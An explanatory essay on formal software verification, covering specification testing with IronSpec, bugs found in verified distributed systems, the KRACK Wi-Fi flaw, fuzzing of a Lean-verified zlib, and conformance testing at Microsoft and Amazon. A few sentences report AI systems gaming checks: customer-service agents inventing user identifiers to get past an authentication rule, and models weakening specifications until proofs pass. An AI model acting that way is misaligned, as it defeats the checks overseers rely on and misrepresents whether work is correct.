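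Suppose the bank prefers refusal and adopts the colleague's version. This corrected specification rejects both bad programs, and all three of the bank's consequences follow from it, provided that the old balance wasn't negative. Comparing it with the original draft would also have exposed the draft's weakness, because the solver could return a case in which a customer withdraws 30 and the balance stays at 100.

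De Millo and colleagues' condition about independence applies here too. They pointed out that programmers change a program after reading its specification, and change the specification after watching the program fail, until neither is much of a check on the other. Two engineers' drafts lose their independence in the same way if the engineers discuss them before comparing them. If the bank has a daily limit that its request didn't mention, both drafts will omit it.

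### Making deliberate changes

Mutation testing means making small deliberate changes and checking whether they are detected. One way is to change the program. *Evaluating LLM-driven User Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a measure of a specification's completeness based on how well the specification distinguishes correct code from buggy variants. For the withdrawal function, a tester could replace old − amount with old, or with old − 2 × amount. The original draft accepts both variants, but the corrected specification rejects them.

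Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead. Suppose a correct program has been proved to meet the draft new ≤ old, for positive amounts that the account can cover. The tool changes ≤ to < and reruns the proof, which still passes because a correct withdrawal always lowers the balance. So the program does more than the draft requires. The two formulas differ only when new = old, so the draft accepts a program that withdraws nothing and the stricter version rejects it. This change wouldn't lead the tester to the double deduction, which satisfies both formulas because it also lowers the balance.

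Testing a specification by changing it requires a finished program and proof, so this check comes last. It too can miss a requirement that both the program and the specification omit. If both lack a daily limit, for example, no small change to either would add one.

### IronSpec on six verified systems

IronSpec applies several of these checks to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Goldweber and colleagues combined three methods:

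- **A sanity checker** looks for inputs that no postcondition uses and outputs that none restricts. It takes no account of what the program is for. On the withdrawal draft, it would give a mild warning about "amount" and a stronger one about "cash".
- **Spec-testing proofs** are examples in the form of small theorems, such as "if old is 100 and amount is 30, the postcondition rejects a new balance of 40". If the verifier can't prove one, the tester tries to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the specification and the tester's expectation really do differ.
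- **Specification mutation** changes one operator or name at a time, discards versions that are vacuous or no stricter than the original, and reruns the full proof with the others.

The small theorems are usually easy to prove. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for practice specifications with planted bugs, and only 21 needed anything beyond the statement, about two more lines each. Together, the 70 theorems exposed every planted bug.

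They then examined six real systems that already had proofs, and found ten bugs in the specifications.

| System | What it does | Bugs | Found with | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | Solves logic problems | 2 | Sanity checker | In one case, a function could ignore its input |
| Eth2.0 | Formalises Ethereum's protocol | 1 | Sanity checker | Part of an output could take any value |
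| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts and decrypts data | 2 | Sanity checker | Encryption could return a zero byte for every message |
| QBFT | Lets computers agree on a blockchain's next block | 3 | Spec-testing proofs | The model of an attacker was wrong, and so was a rule for new blocks |
| Distributed Validator | Lets several computers act as one Ethereum validator | 1 | Mutation | The model didn't pin down which attestations (signed votes) an attacker could create |
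| daisy-nfsd | Serves files over a network | 1 | Mutation | Two operations could always return an error |

The systems' developers confirmed all ten specification faults, though daisy-nfsd's already knew about theirs. The programs themselves often appeared to be correct, but the proof would still have passed if someone had replaced the encryption code with code that returned a zero byte.

The QBFT bugs were the most intricate. QBFT has to work even if some of the computers are malicious, so its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. Computers approve a block with signed "commit seals", and a block with enough seals becomes final. The model should let an attacker copy any seals it receives into another message. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a small theorem stating that an attacker who receives a proposal with a full set of seals can copy them into an announcement of a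 new block. The verifier couldn't prove that the model allowed this, but it could prove that the model forbade it. The original proof of QBFT had therefore covered only attackers weaker than real ones.

They removed the unrealistic limit on copying seals, and the safety proof for the whole system failed. They then constructed a case in which the system was unsafe, which showed that the proof wasn't just missing a lemma. A second mistake made the model too permissive, letting an attacker use honest computers' seals without having received them, which amounts to forging signatures. A third, in the specification of a function that creates blocks, let even an honest computer send a full set of seals immediately. The limit on copying had offset the other two mistakes, so the proof had passed with all three present.

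Goldweber and colleagues report that 61 changed specifications survived every filter, and that 13 of these were false alarms, where the weakness turned out to be intended. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so about half of the survivors there were false alarms, compared with about a fifth overall. The other 36 survivors came from small examples with known bugs. Some of the false alarms were still useful, including a few that showed QBFT's proof would pass with no attackers in the system, which made the testers suspicious of the attacker model.

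The checks took little effort compared with writing a proof of 15,000 or 25,000 lines. The sanity checker's strongest warning revealed one bug immediately, and the other four it pointed to took less than an hour each. The daisy-nfsd bug took one or two hours. Writing a full set of small theorems took from a few hours to several days for the largest systems, which the testers had not known beforehand. Mutation took up to three hours on 21 servers. A team that has already written the proof therefore has little excuse for skipping the checks. But nobody knows how many bugs remain in the six specifications, so we can't tell from the study what share IronSpec finds.

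### Why length matters

A specification helps a reviewer only if it is much easier to judge than the code, since otherwise they could just read the code. De Millo and colleagues claimed that specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI coding, argues that the full specification for a messy application is often longer than the program and harder to write.

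Published figures are scarce, and they measure different things.

| System | Specification | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 4,900 lines, the whole abstract specification | 8,700 lines of C | 1 to 1.8 |
| CompCert (2009) | 1,100 lines, the rules for its source language | 42,000 lines, the whole development | 1 to 38 |
| QBFT | 48 lines, one part of the attacker model | 15,071 lines of code and proof | 1 to 314 |
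| Distributed Validator | 23 lines, one part of the attacker model | 24,747 lines of code and proof | 1 to 1,076 |

Only the seL4 figures compare a whole specification with the code it describes, and they are the least favorable. If a line of Isabelle took an engineer twice as long to read as a line of C, seL4's specification would take longer to read than the kernel. The other ratios are much more favorable partly because they count proofs, which nobody has to read, and because the last two leave out most of the specification.

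A short specification isn't always easy to judge either. The postcondition that nine out of ten programmers wrongly accepted was a single statement.

If a specification has to be long, reviewers can still check it by proving short properties that follow from it, as the seL4 team did with integrity. A complete specification of the French railway's payroll would have to include all 3,000 pay rates, so it might not be much shorter than the program. Clerks could compare the rates with the pay agreement, and a verifier could prove that working an extra hour never lowers anyone's pay. The proof could succeed even if one rate were mistyped slightly too low, but the people being paid could understand the property and say whether it is what they want.

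## Where verified systems have failed

A system can still fail even if its specification passes all of these checks, because a proof covers only part of what runs. The table sorts the documented failures by where the fault was. The runtime is the software that supports a program while it runs, for example by allocating memory.

| Where the fault is | What goes wrong | How people usually notice |
|---|---|---|
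| The specification | It omits something, so a faulty program could also pass | Someone breaks the program on purpose and the proof still succeeds, or an attacker finds the gap |
| Unproved code around the proved part | It behaves differently from what the proof assumes | The system crashes, loses data or gives wrong answers |
| The verification tools | They report success without a valid proof | Someone gives them a false claim and they accept it |
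| The hardware or runtime | It breaks an assumption in the model | Researchers measure a leak, or a program crashes |

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the most systematic evidence. It examined three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data, so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers need a protocol to keep the copies in agreement when messages are late or lost, and programmers often implement such protocols wrongly.

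IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi, verified in Rocq, make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar, also verified in Rocq, provides a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means nobody should see an effect without its cause.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and produced disk errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they had looked specifically for mistakes there.

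| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Surrounding code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The surrounding code, which the study calls the shim layer, connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The parts where the researchers found bugs typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. None of the bugs in specifications and tools had made a server misbehave, but nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang.

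### A request that runs twice

IronFleet's specification bug concerns repeated requests. Suppose a client asks the servers to add 1 to a counter that stands at 0:

1. The client sends the request with a sequence number, say 7.
2. The servers add 1, but the network loses their reply.
3. The client can't tell a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends request 7 again.
4. IronFleet's code recognises the number and does not add 1 a second time.

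The specification did not require step 4. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code so that it no longer recognised repeated requests. The changed program still passed verification, although its counter would now reach 2. If the request had been to withdraw £30, the customer could have lost £60.

They also confirmed the gap from the specifications alone. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of its counter and proved that, after one request to add 1, the counter could have any value.

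IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not require each request to run exactly once, but they did not consider this a bug. They had promised linearizability, which roughly means that the servers together behave like one server handling requests one at a time, and they did not take that to rule out repeats. An application could remove the repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The specification matched what they intended, but a programmer who understood "linearizability" differently could still have built a faulty application on it.

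The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts a message saying the photo is there. A second client that sees the message should check that it can also see the photo. Instead, the program mistakenly checked for the message it had just found, so the check could never fail.

### A Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

A gap in a specification can also harm people directly. In 2017 nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used a protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, the phone and the router work out a key for encrypting their traffic by exchanging four messages, known as the handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) had proved the handshake secure. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the proof showed that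 the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as a device never used the same packet number twice with the same key.

Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt the traffic. When a phone receives the third message, it installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. If the router gets no answer, it sends the third message again, because radio messages often get lost. But many devices then installed the same key again, which reset the packet number to its starting value. An attacker could therefore make a phone reuse packet numbers by blocking its answer.

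The 2005 theorem was still true because the attacker never learned the key. Its model covered how the two sides derive a key but not when a device installs it. The encryption proofs assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake ensured this. Cryptography Engineering concludes that researchers had studied each part closely, but apparently not the two combined. The standard didn't help, since it described the handshake in scattered pieces of pseudocode instead of defining its states formally.

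The first repairs to WPA2 had no proof either. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one and argued informally that it would work, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). It included the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security but turned out to affect it.

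Cremers and colleagues also had to drop the usual assumption in models of this kind, that nobody can decrypt a message without its key. Under that assumption, repeating a packet number does no harm, so the attack can't occur in the model however much of the handshake it includes. Without it, their model of the unpatched design showed the known attacks. They then proved that certain repairs keep the keys secret and let each side confirm who the other is.

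Reproducing a known attack is a good test of a model, because there is little reason to trust a model about new attacks if it misses the known ones. The proof covers the design, however, not the software that each manufacturer writes. On Android 6, for instance, the repeated message made the phone install an all-zero key, which was much worse than the flaw in the standard.

### Mistakes in the code around the proof

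A duplicated message also caused one of Chapar's bugs. One client stores the text "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in another place. The network then delivers the old "NA" update again, and the server applies it, overwriting "Request". A third client reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where "Request" should be, which causal consistency should rule out.

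Chapar's proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its unproved code sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Chapar's developers told Fonseca and colleagues that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as their model describes. That is correct, but users would still have seen wrong data.

Five of the eleven bugs in this group involved communication. In Verdi, spaces and line breaks separated one command from the next, and the code did not check for them inside a command's text. A client could therefore send one command that the server would carry out as several.

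Three more bugs involved the disk. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two operations lost data. In another case, if a temporary problem such as too many open files prevented the server from opening its snapshot, it treated the snapshot as missing and returned results as if earlier operations had never happened.

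The remaining three came from limits on resources. Two involved packets that were too large. The third was in code that Rocq generated from a verified function, which listed the requests a server had missed while offline. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function called itself so many times that it used up the memory reserved for such calls, and the program crashed. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as a failure of the surrounding code, but it could just as well be classified as a runtime failure, because the function was logically correct and the proof did not cover memory use.

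IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three systems and no bugs of this kind. Its developers had proved, among other things, that every message fits into a packet.

### A verifier that accepted everything

The three bugs in verification tools all affected IronFleet, and two of them combined badly:

1. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each file, and Dafny relied on a separate prover called Z3.
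2. The copy of Z3 that came with IronFleet was packaged with incompatible libraries, so it crashed when it started.
3. Dafny printed a summary of the errors that the prover had found. The prover had found none, because it had never run. Dafny then printed another message to report the crash.
4. NuBuild read the summary and stopped before it reached the second message.
5. It reported that verification had succeeded and built the program.

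When the prover crashed, NuBuild would accept any program, even one that asserted "false". Users saw no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. Running out of memory could cause such a crash, so the fault might have appeared only now and then, on one machine in a cluster. NuBuild's developers fixed it by having the tool look for the crash message first.

The third tool bug was similar. If a user interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS, it could report that it had verified the files without errors.

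None of these faults was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the whole set of tools something false, on the machine that will build the real program, and checking that the tools reject it. This takes minutes, so projects have little reason to skip it.

### A compression library verified in Lean

In 2026 a group of ten AI agents rewrote the C compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about the result. In a talk that May, Lean's chief architect summed this up as having proved the code correct (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, shows the theorem on the same slide). For data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level, it is:

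decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

In June, Lean (2026) displayed a version on its website that replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with one that the caller chooses. Both versions apply only to files that the library's own compressor has produced, but an attacker can send the decompressor any file.

A programmer then fuzzed the library and published the results on kirancodes.me as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that signs of verification would not lead the Claude agent running the tests to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million executions, and also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

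It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

- **The archive reader could crash.** A ZIP archive states the size of each compressed file in it. The reader requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes crashed the program. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the library.
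- **Lean's runtime could overflow a buffer.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, in 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime would therefore reserve 23 bytes and let the program write past the end of them.

The buffer overflow was in the C++ runtime underneath the library and affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A fix was awaiting approval when the programmer wrote about it. A malicious file could reach both faults through the same missing check in the archive reader. A proof that the reader never requests more bytes than the archive contains would therefore have blocked this route to the overflow, even without a fix to the runtime.

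According to the Lean project, programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean proofs. Their agreement is good evidence that the theorem is right, but adding more checkers would not have exposed the overflow, because they check proofs and don't run the compression library.

kirancodes.me considers the clean result for the verified code the remarkable part, and compares it with CompCert, in which random testing had found wrong-code bugs only outside the verified passes. The comparison is fair, though the theorem deserves only some of the credit. Lean as a language already prevents most memory errors, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program.

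### Hardware that the model left out

When hardware breaks an assumption, a verified program may show no sign of it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give the example of a program that checks that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. Someone could model the processor's cache and prove that the program affects only the parts of the cache that hold its own variables. But many modern processors guess the result of the check and start reading early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the value, but the read has already left a trace in the cache. Attackers can use such traces to learn secrets, as researchers showed in January 2018 with the Spectre attack.

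seL4 had a smaller failure of this kind. When its developers finished the confidentiality proof in November 2012, they warned that the proof might miss a leak through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads, since their model had no reason to include it. Within a month Anna Lyons had found one, on the very processor for which they had verified the kernel. It was a small piece of state used to coordinate access to memory. The kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another.

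In response, the team used proof to search a detailed model of the Arm instruction set for similar pieces of state. Other researchers had tested the model against real chips. The search was more thorough than reading the manual, but it could find only what the model included.

### What a proof assures

Murray and van Oorschot explain these cases by distinguishing theorems from claims about the world, such as "this system is secure." A theorem follows from axioms and concerns a model, so no event in the world can refute it, whereas only observations can support a claim about the world. Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, leave every theorem about seL4 true, because those theorems assume that memory changes only when something writes to it.

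When researchers call a system "proved secure", they usually mean secure against an attacker with the particular abilities that their model describes. People outside the field tend to hear "secure against every possible attack". Even experts need time to work out what the attacker's modelled abilities are. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in verification, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

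Murray and van Oorschot group a proof's assumptions by who can do something about them. The people who install a system control its configuration, such as whether devices may interrupt the processor, but not what an attacker can do or whether the hardware works as its manual describes. Researchers can also make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker, which they call a moral hazard. IronSpec's testers found such an assumption in QBFT, apparently made by accident.

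Sometimes researchers change the system to suit the proof. A 2018 proof for WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, covers a modified version with an extra message that the real protocol doesn't send. It is hard to tell from such a proof whether the original is secure or whether the extra message stops a real attack.

No one knows how to measure how much assurance a proof still gives once one of its assumptions has failed. For example, seL4's original confidentiality theorem assumes that device interrupts are off. Someone who turns them on and only wants programs kept out of each other's memory probably still gets most of the protection, but the theorem doesn't cover that system. It seems wrong to treat the proof as worthless, though it would also be wrong to keep citing it as if the assumption still held.

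### Whether the pattern favours proof

In all these cases the fault lay outside what had been proved, which is good evidence that proof works. Fonseca and colleagues looked at four comparable systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's reports, at least one in each system. They suggest that verification helps by adding redundancy. For a proved property to fail, the code must be wrong and the specification or the tools must also be wrong in a way that hides that mistake, whereas one mistake is enough to cause a failure in the unverified code around it. In IronFleet, for example, the specification did not forbid running a request twice, but the code was right and nobody was harmed.

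Attackers can also see the boundary between what has been proved and what hasn't. Ordinary bugs turn up wherever programmers make mistakes, so proving 90% of a program might remove most of them. But an attacker needs only one way in and can go straight to the other 10%. Gerwin Klein said of seL4 in 2009 that anyone who wanted to attack its properties would have to look at the assumptions. AI systems have made that search much easier, as the weekend of fuzzing in Lean showed. An AI system under a safety specification might also look for gaps, like the customer-service agents that invented user identifiers to get past an authentication rule.

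Defenders can use the same list of assumptions, and a few hundred lines of connecting code is a manageable amount to test. The tools Fonseca and colleagues built for this detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tools after finding those bugs, so the tools would presumably detect a smaller share of new ones. On balance, the evidence favours proof for software, provided that people put much of the effort it saves into the parts it doesn't cover. For physical systems, the part it doesn't cover is far larger because it includes whatever the world model gets wrong.

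### Why there is no failure rate

The three verified systems had 16 bugs in about 108,000 lines, or 0.15 per thousand. The four unverified systems had 555 reported bugs in about 812,000 lines, or 0.68 per thousand. The verified systems' rate is nearly four-fifths lower, but this comparison alone doesn't show that verification removes that share of bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues decline to make this comparison, for good reasons. The 555 bugs came from user and developer reports in a single year, while researchers found nearly all of the 16 by searching for them. The unverified systems were products with many users and many more features, and the verified ones were prototypes. The line counts for the verified systems probably include proofs, which would make their bug rate look lower.

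A bug count also gives very different faults equal weight. The mistaken check in Chapar's test program counts as one bug, and so does the flaw in WPA2, which affected nearly every device with Wi-Fi.

People wrote about the individual cases because something had gone wrong, so these cases are even less suitable for estimating a failure rate. Nobody has a full list of verified systems with a record of how hard people have searched each one for faults, and a system with no known bugs may be one that nobody has examined.

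Even the most encouraging figure, zero protocol bugs in more than eight months, is hard to convert. Suppose the search had an even chance of finding any given protocol bug. Three such bugs would then all have escaped with probability

(1/2)³ = 1/8

If each bug had a 90% chance of being found, the figure falls to one in a thousand. No one knows which chance is closer to the truth. Researchers could estimate it by planting protocol bugs in verified systems and counting how many a separate team finds.

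## Keeping the specification and the system in step

A proof covers one version of the code, one specification and one set of assumptions about everything else, and any of these can go out of date. A programmer might rewrite the bank's withdrawal function to make it faster, so that the proof no longer applies to the code that runs. The bank might start offering overdrafts while the specification still requires the function to refuse them. Or the specification might assume one withdrawal at a time, and the bank might then start issuing two cards per account. A couple with £100 could then withdraw £80 each from different machines at the same moment. Both calls would start from a balance of £100, so each would meet the specification, but the bank would pay out £160.

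Rerunning the proof would catch only a mistake in the rewritten code. The proof still passes in the cases of the overdrafts and the second card, because neither the code nor the formula has changed.

### Repairing proofs after a change

When engineers have verified the code itself, a proof checker can rerun every proof after each change. A failed proof shows where the change matters, and somebody must then decide whether the new code is wrong or the proof only needs updating.

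In January 2015 someone asked on seL4's mailing list how long the team could keep maintaining the proofs. Gerwin Klein replied that they had been updating and extending them since 2009, and that the work was significant but sustainable. Much of the effort was easy to predict, but a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof. The team tried to pick changes that suited the kernel's design, and tested experimental features without verifying them. Some of those features had waited a long time because they weren't ready for verification. Maintaining a proof can therefore delay or prevent some changes, an effect that a count of person-months doesn't include.

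*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the effort required for one central change to seL4's specification. The confidentiality theorem needed an abstract specification that left no choices open, and the original left many. Removing the choices and repairing the existing proofs took about 18.5 person-months, compared with 20.4 for the confidentiality proof and only 4 for writing the original specification. Klein and colleagues still thought the change worthwhile, because they estimated that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

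There is also more proof to maintain each year. By 2015 the seL4 proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines, two and a half times their 2009 size, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Klein and Kolanski (2021) write in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* that change is inevitable and that changing the proofs takes additional work.

Language models should make proofs easier to maintain. Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks of 2026, and repairing a proof should usually be easier than writing one, since most of the old lemmas still hold. But that project produced new proofs for fixed versions of the code, so it doesn't show that models can keep proofs valid through years of changes. A model that may edit both the specification and the proof could weaken the specification until the proof passes, as some models did when drafting specifications. The obvious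 safeguard is to let the model edit only the proof and have a person decide on any change to the specification.

### Generating tests from a model

Many teams write and check a model, a short formal description of the design, instead of proving their code correct. Checking the model doesn't show that the code follows it, so they also need conformance checking, which tests whether the running implementation's behavior matches the model.

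In *Model Checking Guided Testing for Distributed Systems*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) derive the tests from the model. Their tool, Mocket, tests groups of servers that have to stay in agreement, where a fault may appear only when messages arrive in a particular order.

1. Engineers write the model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the actions that lead from one state to another.
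2. A model checker explores every state the model can reach and produces a map of them. Engineers keep the map finite by limiting the number of servers, faults and requests.
3. Mocket picks routes through the map, skipping many that differ only in the order of unrelated actions. Each route becomes a test.
4. Engineers mark the places in the code that correspond to the model's actions and variables.
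5. Mocket runs the real servers, holds each action back until its turn in the route, and compares the variables with the model after every step.

They tried Mocket on ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, and on two implementations of Raft, a protocol in which servers elect a leader and copy its data. ZooKeeper's map had 105,054 states, and its 44,361 tests took 123 hours to run. One person spent about three weeks writing the ZooKeeper model and marking the code, and repeated rounds of testing took another two weeks. Across the three systems, Mocket found seven bugs in the code, three of them previously unknown, and two apparent errors in Raft's official specification. No test involved more than five servers or five faults, so bugs that need more of either could remain.

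One of the new bugs was in Xraft, a Raft implementation, and Mocket found it within a minute. Suppose there are five servers, so a candidate needs three votes to become leader. The recorded run would look like this:

| Step | Event | Xraft's vote count | Voters in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 1 stands for election and votes for itself | 1 | {1} |
| 2 | Server 1 asks server 2 for its vote | 1 | {1} |
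| 3 | Server 2's "yes" arrives | 2 | {1, 2} |
| 4 | The network delivers the same "yes" again | 3 | {1, 2} |
| 5 | Server 1 becomes leader | 3 | Not allowed |

The model permits the repeated message in step 4 because networks repeat messages. But it stores the voters as a set, and adding server 2 to a set that already contains it changes nothing. Xraft's developers had replaced the set with a count. A checker that compares this count with the size of the set stops at step 4. Without the check, the other three servers could elect a second leader, and users could get conflicting data.

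What the checker finds depends on what the run records. If the run left out the vote count, the checker would stop at step 5, since the model doesn't let a candidate win with two votes out of five. If the run recorded only that server 1 became leader, the checker would find nothing wrong, because server 3 might have voted too.

### Checking recorded runs at Microsoft

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) supports a tamper-proof ledger service. It had 63,000 lines of C++ in 2024, and its developers merged about 16 sets of changes a week, so a one-off check of the code against its specification would soon have been out of date. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe making the check part of the automatic tests that run as the code changes. They added 15 logging statements to the code, recorded test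 runs, and used a model checker to determine whether their TLA+ model could have produced each record.

The logging took about a day. Getting most of the records to agree with the model took two engineer-months, partly because the team had to extend the model checker. A second, simpler model later took about a week. The checker has to fill in events that the record omits, such as lost messages, but it needs to find only one set of events that works. Stopping at the first such set cut one check from about an hour to less than a second.

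In one recorded run, a follower refused an update from the leader, which then lowered its estimate of how much of the follower's data matched its own. The model required the estimate to stay the same. Either the model or the code could have been wrong, so the team changed one line of the model to match the code and tested the model again. A simulation produced a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties, so the fault was in the code. This method of settling disagreements works only if the model's safety properties are right.

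The team found six serious bugs before they affected users, three of them while comparing records with the model. Existing tests had triggered one of these three but missed it because they checked for particular mistakes at particular points, whereas the comparison covered every recorded step. The developers' first repair for another of the six passed all the tests and went into the code. Months later, after they had made the model more accurate, a simulation showed that the repair was unsafe.

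Howard and colleagues also dispute the errors that Mocket reported in Raft's specification. One reported error is that the specification updates the election number and handles a message in two steps, while real servers do both at once. Howard and colleagues consider this a normal way to write a model, and they let the checker join the two steps. The developers also leave the logging out of the version that customers use, so the comparison covers test runs but not the live service.

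### Running the model and the code on the same inputs

If engineers can run a model, they can give it and the code the same random inputs and compare the outputs. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing a model of Cedar in Lean and proving properties of it, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. They wrote the production code separately in Rust, because few programmers know Lean and because they judged that the tools for proving Rust code were not ready. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693. Some of the production code has no counterpart in the model, so they test properties of that code directly, for instance that printing a rule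 and reading it back gives the same rule. Each test runs for six hours a day.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | The validator, which checks rules before use, could run forever |
| Comparing the model with the code | 10 | The code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, where 010 means 8, and the model did not |
| Testing properties of the code | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |

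These totals don't show that testing works better than proof. Eight of the eleven bugs in the last row came from tests of the parser and formatter, which have no model to prove anything about. The other three turned up before the team had finished the proof that might have exposed them.

Testing also missed the endless loop, because very few inputs trigger it. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, a run of five million inputs has about a 0.5% chance of catching it, and daily runs would take 200 days on average to find it.

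When the model and the code disagreed, the model was sometimes wrong. For example, it rejected the address "::", which is valid. In another case, the model and the code measured the length of a text differently. "Naïve" has five characters but takes six bytes in the most common encoding, and either is a reasonable answer. The team eventually dropped the length feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

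Random inputs need careful design, because if a generator creates rules and data independently, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests exercise little except error handling. Cedar's main generator therefore creates a data layout first and then rules to fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it generated were just "true" or "false". A later generator reduced the share to 9.7%. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed malformed input that the generators didn't produce, and three were in functions that no test called. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) reports that the Cedar team was still improving the generators in 2026, when it made one kind of generated structure smaller.

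### When the surroundings change

One of CCF's six bugs was harmless only because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time. While operators are replacing servers, a new leader should need both a majority of the old servers and a majority of the new ones, but the code counted them all together. If operators replaced three servers with five, the five new ones would be a majority of all eight and could elect a leader without any votes from the old three, which could elect another. Changing one server at a time prevents this because the majorities overlap, but a different routine could have broken the service without any change to the code.

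With a written list of assumptions, such as the one in seL4's *Verification*, people at least know what to recheck. A customer who moves to a new chip or adds a network card can review the entries on hardware and direct memory access. Rerunning the proofs would not help, because they assume those entries are true.

Some surroundings change gradually, so no single event prompts a review. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. (The evidence is fairly weak, since a car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.) But human drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and then the estimate may no longer hold.

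A runtime monitor is a program that checks assumptions while the system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining one with two controllers, an arrangement called Simplex. The advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, controls the system as long as the monitored conditions hold. When they fail, a much simpler controller takes over and performs a maneuver that engineers can verify, such as emergency braking. Nobody then has to prove the advanced controller safe, but the monitor, the switch and the backup controller all have to work.

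A monitor also has to hand over to the backup in time. Suppose the self-driving car and the cars around it are travelling at 20 m/s, and a driver cuts in 30 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². That driver stops after 25 m, so the self-driving car has 55 m to stop. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m. The car covers the spare 5 m in a quarter of a second, so the monitor must detect the danger and hand over within that time. If the driver cuts in 24 m ahead, the car has only 49 m, and even an instant handover is too late. A monitor could also count how often drivers cut in this closely, so that the company would learn before a crash that its million-mile estimate was out of date.

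Monitors can miss a lot. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on future events or on physical states that the system can't observe, and that others take too long to compute. For example, a car may be unable to measure how well its tyres grip until it brakes. The monitor may also rely on the same perception system as the controller, so if that system fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too.

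Engineers often have to set a monitor's thresholds by testing, for example how uncertain the perception system may become before the backup takes over. A threshold tuned among polite drivers may be wrong among aggressive ones. The backup also relies on assumptions, such as that stopping is safe, which is usually true but not on a railway crossing. A monitor can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the bank's assumption that withdrawals happen one at a time.

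### Who may change the specification

When a requirement changes, somebody has to notice and update the specification, because the existing proofs will still pass. It helps to change the specification first. Once CCF's recorded runs agreed with its model, the team treated the model as the authority on how the system should behave. When they added a message that lets a retiring leader nominate its successor, they changed the model before the code.

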